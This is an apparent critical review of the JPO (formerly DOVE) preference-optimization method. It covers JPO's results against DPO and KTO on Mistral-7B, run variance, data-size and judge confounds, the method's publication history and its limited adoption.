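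The shared threshold also lets KTO compare responses across instructions indirectly. If one response is labelled good and another bad, the objective favours a higher log-ratio for the good one, even when they answer different instructions. But Ethayarajh and colleagues usually made these labels from conditional comparisons, calling the winner good and the loser bad, an assumption they describe as naive. Labels made this way contain no information about whether the 8 is better than the 3. An annotator who labelled each response by an absolute standard could provide some of that information, but not the order of two good responses.

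KTO also handles mistaken labels differently from JPO. Its gradient shrinks when a response's log-ratio is very far from the reference point in either direction, so a "good" response to which the model assigns extremely low probability has little effect on training. JPO's gradient, like DPO's, is largest when the model's ranking most strongly contradicts the label. This helps if the label is correct but does harm if it is mistaken, and people agreed less often on joint comparisons than on conditional ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that training with KTO may miss difficult examples that the model should learn from.

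Bansal and colleagues describe KTO inconsistently. Their table of earlier methods marks it as unable to handle different instructions, but their text says that one reason for using it as a baseline is that it implicitly compares responses to different instructions. Both descriptions are partly right, because KTO cannot take a judgement between two instruction–response pairs as input but does measure responses to different instructions against a common threshold. The table omits RPO, which explicitly contrasts responses to different instructions and is the earlier method closest to JPO.

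## Results against DPO and KTO, and the reception

Bansal and colleagues tested JPO on Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. For each dataset, they first fine-tuned the whole model on example responses and then applied DPO, KTO or JPO. In this second stage, the DPO and JPO runs used LoRA, which saves memory by training only a small set of added weights. DPO learned from the conditional comparisons, and JPO from both the conditional and joint ones.

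Each model then answered 500 unseen instructions from the dataset's test set. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared every answer with the dataset's "gold" response, and a model's win rate is the share of its answers that won. The judge could also declare a tie, but the researchers don't specify how ties count toward the win rate.

The researchers sampled the models' answers at temperatures of 0.001, 0.5 and 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable one, while at 1.0 it draws tokens according to its own probabilities. The researchers also ran the preference training three times, and the averages cover all runs and temperatures.

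| Method | TL;DR | Anthropic-Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on TL;DR and 3.3 on Anthropic-Helpful, and it led at every temperature. But DPO achieved about four-fifths of JPO's improvement over the SFT model on both datasets.

### How much could be chance

The version in Findings of ACL 2025 also gives the result of each training run:

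| Dataset and method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 64.8% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| TL;DR, JPO | 68.7% | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| Anthropic-Helpful, DPO | 68.1% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic-Helpful, JPO | 72.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% |

When runs are matched by number, JPO scores higher than DPO in every pair, by 3.9 to 6.5 points on TL;DR and by 2.8 to 3.9 on Anthropic-Helpful. But runs of the same method differ by as much as the two methods do. DPO's scores span 4.6 points on TL;DR and 5.4 on Anthropic-Helpful, and JPO's worst run scores below DPO's two best on both datasets.

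The strength of the evidence for JPO's lead depends on whether runs with the same number shared something, such as a random seed. Bansal and colleagues don't specify how they set up the runs, but run 1 was the worst for both methods on both datasets, which suggests that same-numbered runs were related. If so, they should be compared in pairs, and JPO's lead is too consistent to be an accident of training. If the runs were independent, the lead is only about 2 standard errors on TL;DR and 1.4 on Anthropic-Helpful, which chance could plausibly produce.

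### Twice the data

JPO trained on about twice as many decisive comparisons as DPO. On TL;DR, JPO used roughly 14,900 and DPO used 7,200; on Anthropic-Helpful, the numbers were 17,900 and 9,400. Both methods made the same number of passes over their data, so JPO also updated the model about twice as many times.

Bansal and colleagues tested on TL;DR whether JPO's lead over DPO came from its extra data. They trained JPO on an equal mix of conditional and joint comparisons, with the same total as DPO's data. It scored 71.9%, 4.2 points ahead of DPO, so the extra data explains about one point of the original lead. Training on joint comparisons alone gave 71.7%. Given how much runs vary, these two scores and the 72.9% for the full data are too close to rank, but all three are higher than DPO's best run.

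Bansal and colleagues report no equal-sized mix for Anthropic-Helpful, and their other evidence on this dataset is less favourable. In the first version of the paper, they gave a joint-only result of 69%, 2.7 points below DPO's score in the published table. They dropped that figure from later versions. Joint comparisons alone therefore did worse than conditional ones on varied requests, and much of JPO's 3.3-point lead may come from having more data.

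### A weak DPO baseline

The comparison with KTO raises a different doubt, that DPO may simply have done poorly on TL;DR. KTO beat DPO by 3.7 points on that dataset, although it takes no joint preferences as input. If KTO used the same conditional data, as seems likely, changing the loss function was enough to close most of the gap between DPO and JPO.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, could be one reason. Bansal and colleagues tried three learning rates for JPO and then trained DPO with the same settings. They don't mention a separate search for DPO, so DPO may have run at a rate that suited JPO better.

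JPO leads KTO by 1.5 points on TL;DR, and the two tie at a temperature of 0.5. With 500 test instructions, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about two points. Some of that error cancels if every model answered the same instructions, but 1.5 points is still a small margin. The lead shrinks to 0.5 points when JPO trains on the equal-sized mix. On Anthropic-Helpful, JPO leads KTO by 3.5 points, but that dataset has no equal-sized control. The per-run results also omit KTO, so readers can't check whether its runs varied as much as the others.

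### One model as teacher and judge

GPT-3.5-Turbo both labelled the training comparisons and judged the trained models. A model that learned the judge's biases, such as favoring a certain style, would score well without giving better answers.

This affects DPO too, because it was trained on the same judge's labels. The test favours DPO in one respect, because the judge compares two responses to the same instruction, as it did when labelling DPO's data. JPO was trained on about twice as many of the judge's decisions, but the equal-sized mix removes that advantage on TL;DR.

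The win rate may still reward agreement with GPT-3.5-Turbo more than agreement with people. GPT-3.5-Turbo's joint verdicts matched people's less often on TL;DR (60%) than on Anthropic-Helpful (71%), yet training on joint comparisons alone beat DPO on TL;DR and lost to it on Anthropic-Helpful. Two datasets are too few to establish this explanation. A human evaluation of the trained models' responses would test it directly, but Bansal and colleagues used human annotators only to study the comparisons.

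### The untested instruction term

JPO differs from DPO in both its training data and the instruction term in its loss, and no experiment trained on the joint data with a loss that scores only the responses. The results therefore can't show what effect the instruction term has. Relative Preference Optimization would have been an informative baseline because it contrasts responses across instructions using only their response probabilities, but the experiments don't include it.

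### Gains that level off

Bansal and colleagues also varied the number of joint comparisons on TL;DR, using only joint data and a temperature of 0.001. The win rate was 42.4% with 100 comparisons and 71.7% with 9,000. Increasing the number from 4,000 to 9,000 changed the win rate by less than one percentage point.

When trained on 100 comparisons, the model scored about four points below the SFT model at the same temperature. The largest training set had 9,000 comparisons, but the paper's dataset statistics list only 7,700 decisive joint comparisons for TL;DR, and Bansal and colleagues don't explain where the other 1,300 came from.

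Because the gains plateau early, joint preferences are cheap to collect. At the price paid for GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements, 4,000 comparisons cost about $8. The plateau also weakens one of the main arguments for collecting them, which is that a dataset of this size allows some 70 million comparisons. If randomly chosen comparisons stop helping after a few thousand, the rest have little value unless someone finds a way to pick the informative ones. Bansal and colleagues give no matching curve for DPO, so it is unclear whether the gains from conditional comparisons level off at the same point.

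### AlpacaEval 2

Bansal and colleagues tested JPO on a wider range of requests using AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark on which a language model judges the responses. JPO's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers, was 1.8 points higher than DPO's and higher than KTO's.

This experiment used different training data. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraChat-200K, a collection of conversations, and trained the DPO baseline on 60,000 conditional comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. For JPO, they paired a response that had won its comparison under one instruction with a response that had lost under another, and assumed that the winner was better instead of collecting new judgements.

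The paper's annotators confirmed that assumption in only about half of such pairings. The AlpacaEval 2 result therefore shows at most that recombining existing labels across instructions can help, which is the idea behind Relative Preference Optimization. It is not evidence that joint annotation is useful.

Even that conclusion is shaky, because the two methods may not have been tuned equally. Bansal and colleagues tried three learning rates for JPO, but they followed a published recipe for DPO and don't mention tuning it. They also report no repeated runs for this comparison, and repeated runs on the other datasets differed by far more than 1.8 points.

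### Publication history

Bansal and colleagues posted the first version in March 2024 and called the objective DOVE. That summer they presented it at two workshops at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, one on models of human feedback and the other on data-centric research. They renamed the objective JPO in January 2025 and published the final version that July in Findings of ACL 2025, a companion volume to the main proceedings of a large conference on language processing.

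JPO's leads of 5.2 and 3.3 points over DPO stayed the same between versions of the paper, but some of the annotation figures changed. In the first version, Bansal and colleagues reported 74.8% human agreement on Anthropic-Helpful's joint comparisons, while the published table gives 68.8%. The 68% in the published text doesn't match the table because it is the average of the old figures, 62% and 74.8%. The researchers evidently never updated it. The first version also confirms that a comparison earned half credit when only one annotator called a tie, so the 62% agreement on summaries was modest.

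### Early reception and use

The data company Argilla and the consultancy MantisNLP covered the method in May 2024 in a series of explainers on alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) calls DOVE insightful and robust but says it needs more research in different scenarios and on other benchmarks. The explainer summarises the original results and adds no new experiments.

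Argilla's explainer also overstates the evidence in one place. It says that training on joint preferences alone gives better performance "across different contexts", but the joint-only result on Anthropic-Helpful was worse than DPO's. The explainer also changes the paper's shopping example. In the paper, the shopper compares a camera review with a film review. In Argilla's version, the shopper wants structure and detail from a review of an electronic product and personal expression from a film review. This shows how standards vary between contexts, but the shopper no longer compares the two reviews.

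There is little sign that JPO has become a standard tool. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists research that users can reproduce with the TRL library. Its DPO section covers 20 papers and its KTO section covers the original KTO paper, but neither includes JPO or DOVE. The method listed in the index as RPO is Regularized Preference Optimization, which adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss and is unrelated to Relative Preference Optimization.

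JPO's data requirements may have limited its adoption. Most of the variants in TRL's DPO section work on ordinary conditional comparisons, so a developer can switch between them by changing a setting. JPO needs a two-prompt data format and comparisons that existing datasets rarely contain.

The researchers released their trained models, still under the name DOVE, but Hugging Face doesn't track downloads for them, so there is no record of how many people have tried them. All the win rates above come from the group that proposed the method and are for the same 2023 model.

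### Later work on comparisons across prompts

*Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) has a similar name to JPO, but its method is unrelated. It trains models that answer questions about images, and "joint" refers to learning from text and images together. One part of the loss is ordinary DPO. The other takes a fixed response and trains the model to give it the highest probability with the matching image, a lower probability with no image, and the lowest with a similar but contradictory image. No annotator compares answers to different instructions, and the loss has no instruction term.

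Kim and Yoon's method does run into the problem that JPO's instruction term addresses. Their reward formula includes a partition function whose value depends on the image. They drop it when ranking the same response under different images, even though it doesn't cancel there. JPO's solution would require the probability of each image, which a model that generates only text can't provide.

The work closest to JPO's central idea is on reward models. A study by Sun, Shen and Ton from later in 2024 and *Reviving The Classics* both generally found an advantage for comparisons across prompts.

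Bansal and colleagues base their case for cross-prompt comparisons on psychology, claiming that people's preferences depend on context, while Sun and colleagues base theirs on the statistics of the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues' argument doesn't rely on JPO, although they may have known of it.

Their experiments support cross-prompt data more strongly than JPO's do, because they consistently use equal numbers of comparisons and cover more models. However, they don't test JPO's loss, and because their annotator was simulated, it is unclear whether the advantage would hold with human annotators.
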